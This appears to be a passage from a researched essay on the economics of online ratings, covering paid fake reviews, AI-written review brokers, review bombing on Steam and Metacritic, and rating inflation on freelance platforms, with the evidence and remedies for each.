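The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because paid five-star reviews lower the share of one-star reviews while a campaign is running. Suppose 12% of honest reviews give one star. If 40% of all reviews during the campaign are paid, the one-star share falls to 7.2%. When the buying stops, the share returns to 12%, a 67% increase, even though honest customers are no less satisfied than before.

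The fall in ratings to below their level before the campaign is therefore more informative. But after adjusting for competitors, He's dissertation estimates the initial rise at 0.11 stars and the later fall at 0.16. The difference of 0.05 stars only roughly indicates the net decline, because the two estimates use different baselines, but it is much smaller than the raw drop from 4.3 to 4.1.

Some of the one-star reviews may also come from buyers trying to correct an inflated average rather than from buyers of a bad product. The researchers reply that these buyers were harmed anyway, since they paid too much or passed over something better. They also trained a program to distinguish one-star reviews written before a campaign from those written afterwards. The version whose word lists they published classified 61% of reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Phrases such as "waste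 money" and "stop work" pointed to the later reviews, while words for particular products, such as "duvet" and "earplug", pointed to the earlier ones. This pattern is consistent with buyers being disappointed, but the two sets of reviews differ only modestly.

These are also averages, so some sellers may well have bought reviews to launch a good product. But the typical product in the sample looks more like an ordinary one whose seller wanted it to seem excellent than an undiscovered good one.

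### How fake reviews change what people choose

The Amazon data cannot show what customers would have bought if they had seen only honest reviews. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, tested this in an experiment with 10,000 British adults in February 2020. Participants chose a type of product (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners), then picked one of five equally priced products on a site that resembled Amazon. Some won the product they had picked, which gave participants a reason to choose carefully.

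The consumer group Which? funded the research and had already tested the products. In each category it rated one product a "Best Buy", another a "Don't Buy" and the remaining three in between. Participants did not see these ratings. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions of the site, five of which promoted the Don't Buy product.

| What participants saw | Chose Don't Buy | Chose Best Buy |
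| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest ratings and reviews | 10.5% | 28.3% |
| Inflated star rating | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Inflated rating and fake written reviews | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Inflated rating and clumsy fake reviews | 21.5% | 24.0% |
| Inflated rating, fake reviews and a platform endorsement | 24.7% | 24.6% |
| The same, with a warning banner | 18.9% | 23.9% |

An inflated rating combined with fake written reviews more than doubled the share of people who chose the worst product. Clumsy reviews worked almost as well as more careful ones, even though some praised a face cream and in others the reviewer admitted being paid. People shown the clumsy reviews were slightly less likely to say they had read the reviews, so many may have responded to the general impression of praise without reading the text.

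To put a value on these mistakes, the researchers gave a separate group of 1,000 adults full information about the products, including the Which? test scores, and asked how much they would pay for each. A random draw set the price, and participants bought a product only if their stated amount was above it, so overstating or understating what it was worth to them could only hurt them. On average, they valued the Best Buy headphones at £25.78 and the Don't Buy pair at £6.49.

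By this measure, inflated stars and fake written reviews cost participants about £7 each, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. The loss was 8 cents per dollar for people who said they did not trust Amazon reviews and 13 cents for those who said they did. Fake reviews did more harm to frequent Amazon users than to occasional ones, which suggests that people do not learn to spot them with experience. Frequent users also took about 30 seconds less to complete the task.

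The 12-cent figure is not an estimate of the loss across Amazon as a whole. The researchers always gave the fake reviews to the worst product, which raised its rating by almost one and a half stars, to 4.8. The typical product in the Facebook study already had a good rating, and a campaign changed that rating much less. The higher rating also moved the bad product up the search page, so part of the rating's effect came from position. Participants had to buy something, whereas in practice some wary shoppers would buy nothing.

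The warning banner told shoppers that some reviews might be fake and advised them to read the comments instead of relying on stars alone. It reduced the share choosing the Don't Buy product by 23% and recovered about 44% of the lost value. The banner did not raise the share choosing the Best Buy, so those who changed their minds mostly moved to a middling product. The average gain was about £3 with a standard error of £1.60, so the true benefit could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

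Osborne is less hopeful and concludes that awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews. The two positions are partly compatible, since a banner reaches shoppers as they choose and a general campaign does not. But shoppers who know that fake reviews exist still need to work out which products have them. The UCLA Anderson Review, a business-school publication, describes a test in which people repeatedly trusted products that had bought reviews or suspected honest ones.

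Shoppers' suspicion of reviews may also affect honest sellers and prices. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) modeled demand when shoppers judge products partly by how far they trust the reviews. In their simulations, fake reviews made consumers worse off, moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones, and eventually hurt Amazon too. Most of the loss to consumers came from believing false information. Mistrust also led to bad purchases, but it did less damage overall because sellers competed harder on price when ratings counted for less.

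### The trade in 2026

Review buying has spread well beyond sellers of cheap goods on Amazon. Osborne mentions reports of Canadian professional practices paying for Google reviews, and argues that honest businesses feel pressure to do the same when their competitors cheat. Facebook groups still operate alongside specialised brokers, who keep changing their methods to avoid detection. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against the company.

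In September 2026, Singapore's competition and consumer regulator announced action against the director of a company called Reputifly for allegedly supplying fake reviews to about 100 businesses. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that the clients included funeral firms, hair studios and restaurants. The director has admitted generating the reviews and paying people to post them, and 45 businesses have admitted buying them.

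Clients bought packages for S$139 to S$219. An online dashboard took details from a business's existing four- and five-star Google reviews and used generative AI to write new ones. The software varied the style and added local references and small imperfections. Some reviews began with doubts about the business before describing a good experience. Clients could edit the text, and people recruited through Telegram then posted it for money. The operation told them to avoid duplicates, which might attract attention.

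The broker also promised to replace reviews that a platform removed, up to 30% of the number purchased. A client that bought ten reviews and had three deleted would still end up with ten. Such a guarantee does not protect the client from a penalty against the business itself.

In an earlier Singapore case, the same regulator found in 2025 that a car-care business had spent two years posting its own fake five-star reviews, with text written by AI, under the names of real customers. According to CCCS's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025), the investigation began after one customer found a review that she had not written. The later division of labour, in which a broker pays people to post, avoids that risk because the account holders have agreed to take part.

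AI probably lowers the cost of fake reviews most on services such as Google Maps, where reviewers do not have to prove a purchase. A broker there needs little more than text and believable accounts. AI saves an Amazon seller much less, because the reviewer still has to buy the product and the seller still has to reimburse them.

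## Review bombing by real users

Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, define a review bomb as a large, quick surge of reviews that a group coordinates to sway opinion about a product or business. It has three identifying features: the ratings arrive in a burst, the raters act together or answer the same call, and they are motivated by something other than the product. Most participants are unpaid, use their own accounts and believe in their cause, unlike paid reviewers on Amazon, who work for the seller whose product they praise.

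Motive is the hardest of these to establish. Cantone and colleagues distinguish judgements of fact, such as a complaint that a game crashes, from judgements of value, such as a complaint that its maker behaves unethically. Value judgements drive most review bombs, but one review can contain both.

Some attacks only look like review bombs. A hotel that posts one-star reviews of its neighbour has a commercial motive and hides it, whereas review bombers often announce their motives. In February 2020, the game *Kunai*'s rating on Metacritic, a site that collects ratings from critics and the public, fell from 8.1 to 1.7 within a day. One person using many accounts caused the drop, which makes it a Sybil attack rather than a review bomb.

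Sincere complaints can also arrive in a burst. Buyers gave *Cyberpunk 2077* very low scores when it came out in 2020 because it had severe technical problems. Coronado-Blázquez (2024), in *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, notes that the game's average score had reached 7.1 three years later, after updates improved it.

### Three cases

In 2008 players filled the Amazon page of the game *Spore* with negative reviews because its publisher, Electronic Arts, had added copy protection that allowed only three installations. It was among the first events that journalists called a review bomb. The reviews came in a coordinated burst, but the motive was a complaint about the product, since a customer who replaced a computer a few times could lose the use of the game. Many reviewers were joining a campaign, so their ratings were not independent, and those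 who had not played the game could not judge its quality.

In a clearer example, players bombed five titles by the Polish studio CD Projekt Red after it took a public stance on the war in Ukraine, according to *Defusing the Bomb* (Ribeiro, 2026). One of them, *The Witcher 3*, had been on sale since 2015, and the players were not objecting to the game itself. They owned it and could judge it, but their ratings broke the condition that reports concern the service itself. Players have also used the tactic for quite different causes, such as when they bombed *Feed the Cups* after its developer made sexist remarks in an interview.

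Ratings by people who were never customers break more conditions. After the 2016 bombings in New York and New Jersey, people reviewed a restaurant in Elizabeth, New Jersey, where they had never eaten, because the suspect's family owned it. Many joked that the chicken was "the bomb". These reviewers could not judge the food, were not writing about the service, and were all reacting to the same news story. Any who pretended to have eaten there also broke the condition that reviews be honest.

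In the last two cases, the seller's score fell for reasons unrelated to its service. A seller who expects this has a reason to shift effort from serving customers well to staying out of the news.

### How far scores move on Steam

The best measurements of review bombing come from video games, especially from Steam, the largest shop for PC games. Only people who have a game in their Steam account can review it. They either recommend it or don't, and its score depends on the share who do. Valve, which owns Steam, publicly marks periods when it believes a review bomb took place.

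Ribeiro collected 103.7 million reviews and found 118 games with marked periods. After reading the reviews from those periods, Ribeiro dropped 29 games. The reviews were mostly favourable for 16 of these games and showed no consistent outside grievance for seven. The other six had too few reviews or implausibly long marked periods.

The remaining 89 bombs contained 292,916 reviews. Most of the periods that Valve marked lasted between 10 and 100 days, and 87.6% of the bombs came more than a year after the game's release. About 80% of the targeted games normally had fewer than one negative review in five, but during the bombs the median share of negative reviews was over half.

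The participants' accounts do not look like throwaways. Their median playing time before posting was about 125 hours, compared with 100 for other reviewers, and only about 10% took part in more than one bomb. These comparisons are imprecise because Ribeiro counted every review in a marked period as part of the bomb, including those by ordinary customers.

The data probably also miss many review bombs. Ribeiro counts nine for 2019, but Valve's own figure was 44, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020). Part of the gap may be because Ribeiro recorded only one period per game.

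Suppose a game has 5,000 reviews, 85% of them positive, and a bomb adds 1,000, of which 60% are negative. The score falls to 77.5%, and Steam's label drops from "Very Positive", which starts at 80%, to "Mostly Positive". The same bomb would lower the score of a game with 100,000 reviews only from 85% to 84.6%. For 40% of the games in Ribeiro's sample, the bomb made up less than 1% of all reviews, so it could not have lowered the lifetime score by one percentage point. Steam also shows a separate score for recent reviews, which a bomb can change much more.

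If nobody removes the ratings, the score stays low after the burst ends. The smaller game would need 3,000 more reviews at its old 85% rate to get back to 80%, which would take 15 months at 200 reviews a month.

### Two campaigns on Metacritic

Metacritic lets anyone rate a game from 0 to 10 without proof of having played it. When Sony released *The Last of Us Part II* in June 2020, critics on the site gave it an average of 9.5, but within days the users' average was 3.4. Many of the review bombers objected to the game's female leads and gay characters. After 40 days and about 65,000 reviews, the users' average had settled at 5.7, still below the site's norm of about 7.

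The partial recovery was partly due to a counter-campaign. Cantone and colleagues found that people gave the game 10 to offset the zeros, and some admitted that it did not deserve a 10. About 70% of the scores in the 51,120 English reviews were 0, 1 or 10, so an average of 5.7 reflected very few people's opinions.

Cantone and colleagues looked for fake reviews using signs such as near-identical usernames and repeated text. They found 1,722 very suspicious reviews, under 4% of the total, though Metacritic may already have deleted others. About 79% of the accounts had never reviewed anything else, which might be a sign of throwaway accounts, but they gave a higher average score (5.15) than experienced users did (4.63). Since the bombers were trying to lower the score, this is some evidence that they did not rely on false accounts more than their opponents did. The study covers one game, and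 Cantone and colleagues do not claim that every review bomb provokes a counter-campaign.

Coronado-Blázquez searched Metacritic more widely, treating a PC game as a possible target if critics rated it at least four points higher than users did. The 68 games this picked out averaged 777 reviews each, compared with 80 for other games. But a gap between critics and users does not show that the reviewers coordinated or had an outside motive. The words most typical of the hostile reviews concerned particular companies, money, remakes of old games and broken promises, and political terms were absent. Many of these reviewers may simply have disliked what they bought. The rule can also miss real review bombing, because the gap can narrow over time. By the time of the study, it had shrunk to 3.5 points for *The Last of Us Part II*.

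*Dataset of Negative Reviews from Steam and Metacritic* (Gutiérrez-Manjón, Gómez García and Bonales Daimiel, 2026) contains 18,250 reviews of six games that a Steam group had flagged for "woke" content. It allows a comparison between Steam and Metacritic, a site that anyone can use. Because it includes only negative reviews, it cannot be used to measure how far a campaign moved a score.

### Whether sales fall

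There is little causal evidence on how review bombing affects sales. Neither Ribeiro nor Cantone and colleagues measured sales. Fernandes (2017), in *Playing the Online Word-of-Mouth System*, matched similar games, compared changes in their numbers of owners, and found no statistically significant effect of user reviews. That study examined reviews in general rather than review bombing, and its failure to detect an effect is weak evidence that none exists.

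Simply comparing sales before and after a review bomb would be misleading, because the event that angers reviewers can also drive customers away. If a publisher raises its prices, sales may fall with or without a bomb. Publicity may also bring in new buyers. Luca's estimate for restaurants on Yelp suggests that a lasting drop in a rating would hurt sales, but readers who can see why a page is full of one-star reviews may ignore them.

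A better test would compare similar review bombs before and after March 2019, when Valve began to exclude some of them from its scores. If the score itself drives sales, the later bombs should have reduced sales less.

### Remedies and their costs

Valve uses software to look for unusual review activity on every game in near real time. The software cannot identify the cause of a burst, so a team of people investigates. If they decide the burst is off-topic, Valve informs the developer and leaves every review from that period out of the score, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve to remove "off topic" review bombs from Steam user scores*. The reviews stay on the page, and users can change a setting to count them again.

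Valve treats a review bomb as off-topic if its subject is unrelated to how likely future buyers are to be happy with the game. Its announcement, reproduced in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*, concedes that there is "a grey area". GamesBeat's *Valve plans to mitigate 'off-topic review bombs' on Steam* gives the example of *Devotion*, a Taiwanese horror game with a hidden insult to China's president, Xi Jinping. That case was fairly easy, but copy protection is harder. Valve decided to treat it as off-topic because the typical player cares little about it, so a protest like the one over *Spore* would probably not count toward a game's Steam score today.

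The main drawback, as GamingOnLinux (2019) pointed out, is that sincere reviews from the period stop counting too. In Ribeiro's sample, 43% of the reviews in marked periods recommended the game, although some of these were themselves protests. Players angry about female generals in *Total War: ROME II*, for example, posted misogynistic comments under positive ratings. Valve also mistakenly marked a period for *Tools Up!* in which reviewers were mostly complaining about the game itself, including its lack of multiplayer functions, and another for a game with six reviews in total.

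Proof of purchase would have stopped most of the strangers who reviewed the New Jersey restaurant. Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site, introduced a similar check that confirms reviewers bought a ticket. Such checks do not stop angry customers, who may instead target another product. When the publisher of *Borderlands 3* agreed to sell it at first only through the Epic Games Store, a rival to Steam that had no user reviews, players review-bombed *Borderlands 2* on Steam because they already owned it. Proof of purchase also excludes people who bought the product elsewhere or received it as a gift.

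Delaying user reviews works against people who rate a product before they could have tried it. Rotten Tomatoes stopped accepting audience reviews before a film's release, and Metacritic now makes users wait after a game's release before reviewing it. Coronado-Blázquez puts the wait at 48 hours. During that time, buyers cannot warn one another in reviews about a broken product. A delay at launch would also miss most of the review bombs on Steam, which came more than a year after release.

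A site can freeze a business's page, refusing new reviews until attention fades, as Yelp does for some businesses in the news. This works well for a restaurant targeted by people who have never eaten there. But if the restaurant is in the news for food poisoning, a freeze blocks customers' reports when they are most useful.

Cantone and colleagues propose accepting ratings before a product's release instead of delaying them. The site would keep these ratings and let the same users rate again afterwards. The change would show whether the product met each person's expectations, and a sudden rush of new accounts before release would be easier to recognise as suspicious. They also suggest that experienced users act as jurors who help decide how much weight each review gets. The site would choose which reviews each juror saw, so that jurors could not choose products they wanted to help or harm.

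### Protest and the score

These remedies may also silence protest that companies ought to hear. The Next Web argues that developers can easily ignore complaints on social media, but not a falling score that threatens sales. In 2024, players posted more than 200,000 negative reviews of *Helldivers 2* within days of Sony saying they would have to link a PlayStation account. Sony backed down, perhaps as much because of the press coverage as the score. *Dead by Daylight and TheBurntPeanut DLC Controversy Exposes the Growing Power* (Milburn, 2026), a report on a dispute over a streamer's add-on, likewise argues that players now have great power over a game's reputation.

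The largest review bomb in Ribeiro's sample supports the objection. In 2023 players of *War Thunder* posted about 100,000 reviews in 44 days, largely because updates had made some items much harder to get without paying. Valve marked the period as off-topic, though the change would surely affect whether a new player enjoyed the game. The motives were mixed, and one reviewer told the developer, "i just need YOU to lose".

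Valve can also have a stake in the dispute. In 2015 players review-bombed *Skyrim* because Steam had begun charging for modifications made by other players, and Valve withdrew the scheme. If that happened now, Valve's staff would decide whether a protest against Valve counted. Cantone and colleagues warn that when a platform steps in, people may conclude it has taken sides.

A platform can show a score and a record of complaints separately. Steam partly does this, since reviews excluded from the score remain readable and a chart marks the period. It could also put a notice beside the score stating how many owners objected, when, and to what. Shoppers who care about copy protection or a studio's politics would learn of the dispute, and others would still have a usable score. But protesters would lose some leverage, because much of it comes from lowering the score that every shopper sees.

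Someone would also have to sort the complaints, and reviewers can disguise their motives. As the campaign against *The Last of Us Part II* went on, more of the lowest-scoring reviews discussed only technical matters. Cantone and colleagues suggest that bombers may have realised openly political attacks were backfiring. On Steam, accusations of fraud and demands for refunds made up about 75% of the negative reviews that Ribeiro could sort by topic, and some came from players whose real grievance was political. A platform that sorted reviews by their wording would count many of these as complaints about the product.

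## Rating inflation among honest raters

Scores can lose their meaning even without cheating by sellers or protests by crowds. On many platforms, almost everyone has an excellent rating. Garg and Johari cite research showing that almost 95% of Airbnb hosts averaged 4.5 stars or more, and that an Uber driver with 4.6 stars risked removal from the app. High averages alone do not prove that raters have become lenient, because a platform may have attracted good sellers and removed bad ones. To find out, researchers need to follow ratings over time and compare them with another measure of raters' satisfaction.

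*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines ratings on a large online labour market, which Garg and Johari identify as oDesk. Employers there hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry, and rate them from one to five stars when a job ends. The researchers report that the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years, although their charts run from 2007 to 2016. The average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars, and almost half of that increase came in 2007.

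Average scores also rose in the four other marketplaces for which data were available. One was a service platform that assigns each customer a nearby provider, so its scores could not have risen because customers learned to choose better providers.

### Separating lower standards from better work

Filippas and colleagues first checked whether ratings on the labour platform had risen because the mix of users or jobs had changed. Ratings rose by much the same amount among first-time and experienced employers, in cheap and expensive jobs, and in first and repeat jobs between the same two people. A change in the mix is therefore an unlikely explanation, but better work overall could still explain the rise.

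Private ratings provided a better test. From April 2013, the platform also asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who privately said "definitely not", 28.4% gave the freelancer four stars or more in public. Almost no one praised a freelancer in private and criticised them in public.

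In June 2014 the platform replaced the private question with a score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the average private score fell while the average public score rose, although the same employers were rating the same jobs. If better work had caused the rise in public scores, private scores should have risen too. However, the comparison covers only a short period, and most of the rise in public scores had happened years earlier.

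For the longer period, Filippas and colleagues trained a program on 1,492 written reviews from the earliest months to predict a star rating from the words, then ran it on later reviews. The average rating rose from 3.96 stars at the start of 2006 to 4.86 ten years later. Based on the early raters' standards, the program predicted an average of only 4.25 for the later reviews. On this estimate, lower standards account for 0.61 of the 0.90-star increase, or about 68%. When they trained the program on a larger set of reviews from later years, the estimated share was about 57%.

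Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in an earlier version of *Reputation Inflation*, also compared identical sentences in reviews from 2008 and 2015. The same sentence came with 0.11 more stars in 2015, about half of the overall rise in ratings between those years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The researchers regard their estimates as lower bounds, because written praise can inflate too. One employer described a freelancer's work as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But the method can also overstate inflation. A few words are only a rough guide to satisfaction, so a program that learns from them tends to predict scores close to the average it was trained on. If employers really became happier by 0.4 stars and the program detected only half of that, the method would wrongly count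 the other 0.2 stars as inflation. This problem could not easily explain a full extra star for "terrible" work, and it does not affect the private scores.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) attributed at least 35 to 45% of the rise in ratings to lower standards. The journal version, *Reputation Inflation* (2022), attributes "much of" the rise to inflation.

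### What inflated ratings can still tell buyers

Readers can allow for a general rise in scores until most scores reach the maximum, at which point good and excellent freelancers have the same rating. To measure this loss of information, Filippas and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in scores was noise rather than lasting differences between freelancers. The share rose from 32% in 2007 to 70% in 2016.

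This calculation assumes that the spread of freelancers' abilities stayed the same. If the weakest freelancers left, those who stayed would be more alike, and noise would account for a larger share of the variation even if raters had kept their standards.

Inflated ratings can still be useful for some purposes. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to data from eBay, where nearly all feedback is positive. After 25 transactions, the model identified a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. When complaints are rare, even one or two can be very informative. A buyer who only wants to avoid bad sellers may therefore need little more than a long record with few complaints. But an employer choosing the best of ten well-rated programmers needs finer distinctions, and a freelancer who has done only three jobs doesn't have a long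 record yet.

### When private ratings became public

In March 2015 the labour platform began showing each freelancer's average private score to prospective employers. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so freelancers could not tell who had given which score. Employers could still be candid without being identified, but a low score could now make it harder for the freelancer to get work.

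Private scores began rising immediately, while the wording of the reviews hardly changed. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the gap between the actual score and the one predicted from the wording jumped by 0.07 points and then widened by 0.011 points a month. These are small changes on a ten-point scale, but the average was already about 9.1. Filippas and colleagues calculated that the average would reach 10 in about seven years if the trend continued, although they expected the rise to slow near the ceiling.

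The timing suggests that employers raised their scores because the scores had begun to matter. Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation, since freelancers could not identify who had marked them down. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers did not want to damage someone's prospects. They also mention that freelancers may have started asking for good private scores once these appeared on their profiles. In a survey by the platform, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback.

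The platform had collected candid ratings by promising that they would not affect freelancers, but ratings can discipline freelancers only if they have consequences.

### A model of the reluctant critic

Filippas and colleagues built a model of this dilemma. An employer who receives good work always gives a good rating. One who receives bad work can report it honestly or give a good rating anyway, and chooses the good rating if

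b ≤ c × Δw

Here b is the benefit the employer gets from telling the truth, such as the satisfaction of helping other employers. Δw is the pay the worker loses from a bad rating, and c is the fraction of that loss the employer also feels through guilt, complaints or lost cooperation.

The pay a worker loses depends on what future employers infer from a rating, and so on how honest other raters are. If p is the share of employers who report bad work honestly, then

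Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − pk²)

where θ is the share of workers who are good, q_H and q_L are the chances that good and weak workers succeed at a job, and k is the overall chance of bad work.

Suppose a job is worth $100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Half the workers are good and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half succeed 20% of the time. If all employers are honest, a worker with a good rating has an 80% chance of being a good worker and can charge $68. A worker with a bad rating can charge $32, so a bad rating costs the worker $36.

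If employers stop reporting bad work, a good rating no longer shows much about a worker, and its value falls towards $50. Employers would still believe a bad rating, because nobody gives one falsely in this model, so a worker who received one could still charge $32. The cost of a bad rating therefore falls from $36 to $18.

The fall in cost conflicts with the usual explanation of inflation, which Filippas and colleagues also give, that bad ratings do more harm as they become rarer. In their basic model, inflation reduces the penalty, which slows further inflation. Suppose telling the truth is worth $10 to every employer, and the fraction c is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bad ratings then fall from 50% of the total and settle at about 22%, with about 43% of employers reporting bad work honestly.

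To model how a bad rating can become more damaging, the researchers added a third outcome, a disaster that only weak workers can cause and that employers always report. Suppose good workers succeed 90% of the time and have ordinary failures 10% of the time, while weak workers succeed 50% of the time, have ordinary failures 40% of the time and cause disasters 10% of the time. If employers report honestly, a worker with a bad rating has a one-in-six chance of being good. If employers excuse all ordinary failures, only disasters earn bad ratings, and that chance falls to zero.

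In this example the penalty grows slightly, because a bad rating loses more value than a good one. With other numbers, the penalty shrinks even in the extended model. Evidence from eBay suggests that rare complaints can sharply hurt a seller's sales growth. Garg and Johari cite a finding by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu that a seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a decline of 8%.

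Ratings become uniformly good only if even the employer least sensitive to the worker's loss would rather give a good rating than an honest bad one. In the basic example, every employer would have to feel at least 56% of that loss. Filippas and colleagues think complete inflation is likely where the benefit of honesty is close to zero. But inflation on the platform they studied was still incomplete in 2016, when about 15% of jobs received less than five stars.

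The model also rests on the assumption that raters feel some of the harm they cause. This is plausible when an employer has spent weeks working with a freelancer, but much less so when a shopper gives a kettle two stars, which may explain why product ratings are more spread out. Filippas and colleagues cite studies in which average ratings on Amazon fell over time. The difference depends on how personal the exchange feels, which a business can change. Filippas and colleagues also cite Davide Proserpio and Georgios Zervas, who found that hotels received fewer negative reviews after managers began replying to them.

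### Retaliation and simultaneous disclosure

Raters have a more selfish reason to be generous when the other party can rate them back. eBay once let buyers and sellers rate each other, and whoever waited could see the other's rating before responding. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied about 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007 and found clear signs that sellers used this advantage.

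When the seller rated second, the two ratings usually matched, with a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the buyer rated second, the correlation was only 0.35. Shared annoyance at a bad deal would not explain why the order mattered so much. When both left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. The median seller who gave a negative rating did so within a day if the buyer had left a negative one, but took about three days if the buyer had left a positive one.

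Retaliation could hurt buyers because many of them also sold on the site, and eBay combined their buyer and seller feedback into one score. Retaliating also gave sellers some leverage, since eBay would remove both ratings if the two sides agreed to withdraw them. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions, far more than the ratings suggested. Many of these buyers may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation.

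One remedy is simultaneous disclosure, in which the platform hides both ratings until both parties have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed. MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, worked this way, and 18.7% of its buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or withdrawn, compared with 1.4% on the American site. Brazilian buyers gave feedback about as often as American ones, so hiding the ratings does not seem to have discouraged them from rating. But the gap may also reflect worse deliveries or harsher rating customs in Brazil, which a comparison between countries cannot separate from the effect of simultaneous disclosure.

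RentACoder, a marketplace for programmers, switched to simultaneous disclosure in 2005. The correlation between the two parties' ratings then dropped from 0.62 to 0.21, which suggests that they had stopped responding to each other's ratings. But average ratings did not change significantly, and programmers received fewer ratings than before. On Airbnb, according to research cited by Filippas and colleagues, simultaneous disclosure lowered the share of five-star reviews by only 1.5 percentage points. The labour platform where perfect ratings rose to 85% had used simultaneous disclosure from the start.

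A platform can also stop sellers from retaliating by letting only buyers give ratings. Bolton and colleagues found that Amazon's German site, which in effect did this, had more varied ratings than eBay, but that its buyers left feedback on only about 41% of purchases, compared with roughly 70% on eBay. eBay added anonymous ratings of sellers in 2007 and later stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Filippas and colleagues cite a study which found that eBay's ratings became more informative and its buyers more satisfied once sellers could no longer retaliate.

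Simultaneous disclosure and one-sided ratings protect raters from reprisals, but neither removes the reluctance to harm someone that the labour platform's experience points to.

### Asking only the satisfied customers

Selective solicitation can also raise a seller's average. Suppose 80 of a seller's 100 customers would give five stars and 20 would give two, and 30% of each group leave a review without being asked. The average is 4.4. If the seller reminds only the satisfied customers and doubles their response rate, the site receives 48 five-star reviews and six two-star reviews, and the average rises to 4.67. Reminding everyone would have left it at 4.4.

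According to Bolton and colleagues, eBay sellers commonly asked buyers for feedback after a smooth sale, often adding that they had already given the buyer a positive rating or would give one in return. These requests had some value for the market because they prompted ratings for successful sales that might otherwise have gone unrated. But a seller who sends them only after smooth sales will also have a better-looking record than one who sends none.

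The effect is stronger when unhappy customers are already less likely to write reviews. This seems true on Airbnb, where an experiment cited by Garg and Johari found that getting more guests to leave reviews produced more negative ones. A platform can counter selective solicitation by sending all the reminders itself, at the same time and in the same words. But it cannot easily stop sellers from sending their own, and rules against paid praise do not help because these sellers are not paying for reviews.

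Counting missing reviews against sellers, as Nosko and Tadelis did on eBay, does not solve the problem either. In the example, the seller's selective reminders double the share of all sales that earn a positive review, from 24% to 48%. A platform that ranked sellers by this measure would give them another reason to remind their happiest customers to leave reviews.

### Changing the words on the scale

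A quota is one direct way to stop everyone receiving top marks. The US Army, for example, lets senior officers give a "most qualified" rating to no more than half of the people they assess. A quota would be hard to impose in a marketplace, because customers rate sellers one at a time and may rate only a few in a year.

Garg and Johari tested a milder approach on the same labour platform for 90 days in the summer of 2018. They suspected that employers did not feel dishonest giving five stars for mediocre work, because five stars had come to mean "acceptable". They thought employers would find it harder to justify calling a mediocre freelancer the best they had ever hired. The platform added one optional question to the private part of its feedback form and randomly assigned employers to different versions. More than 66,000 employers submitted feedback during the test.

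Each version had six possible answers, scored here from 0 to 5. The verbal scales had two negative answers, one neutral and three positive, so an employer could praise a freelancer without choosing the top answer.

| Version of the question | Highest answer | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall rating in numbers | 5 | 4.59 |
| Overall rating in adjectives | Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| Comparison with expectations | Beyond what I could have expected | 3.34 |
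| Comparison with other freelancers hired | Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.76 |
| The same comparison, with a promise that the answer would not affect the freelancer's score | Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.78 |
| The same comparison, with answers in random order | Best Freelancer I've Hired | 3.46 |

Top ratings made up 80.6% of answers on the numerical scale but at most 35.8% on the verbal scales. The first and second versions asked the same question, so the difference between their results came from the answer options.

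The verbal answers also predicted rehiring better. Freelancers whom employers called the best they had hired were 1.56 times as likely as average to be hired again by the same employer during the test, compared with 1.18 times for those given a numerical 5. Freelancers with a numerical score below 5 almost never got further work, so the numerical scale worked much like a yes-or-no question, while the verbal scales separated good freelancers from exceptional ones.

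Promising employers that their answers would not affect the freelancer's score made almost no difference to their ratings. If concern for freelancers had been keeping ratings high, the promise should have lowered them. This is some evidence that habit matters as well as kindness, though employers may already have assumed that an optional private question would do no harm. Garg and Johari did not test the promise with the numerical scale, where inflation was worst.

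The improvement lasted for the 90 days of the test. Average answers on the verbal scales did not visibly rise, whereas average ratings on a new numerical scale on the same platform in 2007 rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 stars in the first three months. However, answers from employers who gave at least ten ratings did rise, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings, which is more than the gap between the average numerical answer and the average comparison with other freelancers. Garg and Johari also had to exclude some employers, disproportionately the busiest ones, because of an error in assigning the versions, so the test may understate the rise among frequent raters.

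Garg and Johari have no data beyond the test's three months. They expect a steady supply of new employers to keep ratings from inflating quickly, but they accept that employers could eventually become more lenient again. The answers in the test were also private, and private scores on this platform had started to rise in 2015 as soon as they could affect a freelancer's chances of getting work. A fairer test would publish the verbal ratings and follow them for several years.

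## Sybil attacks and disposable identities

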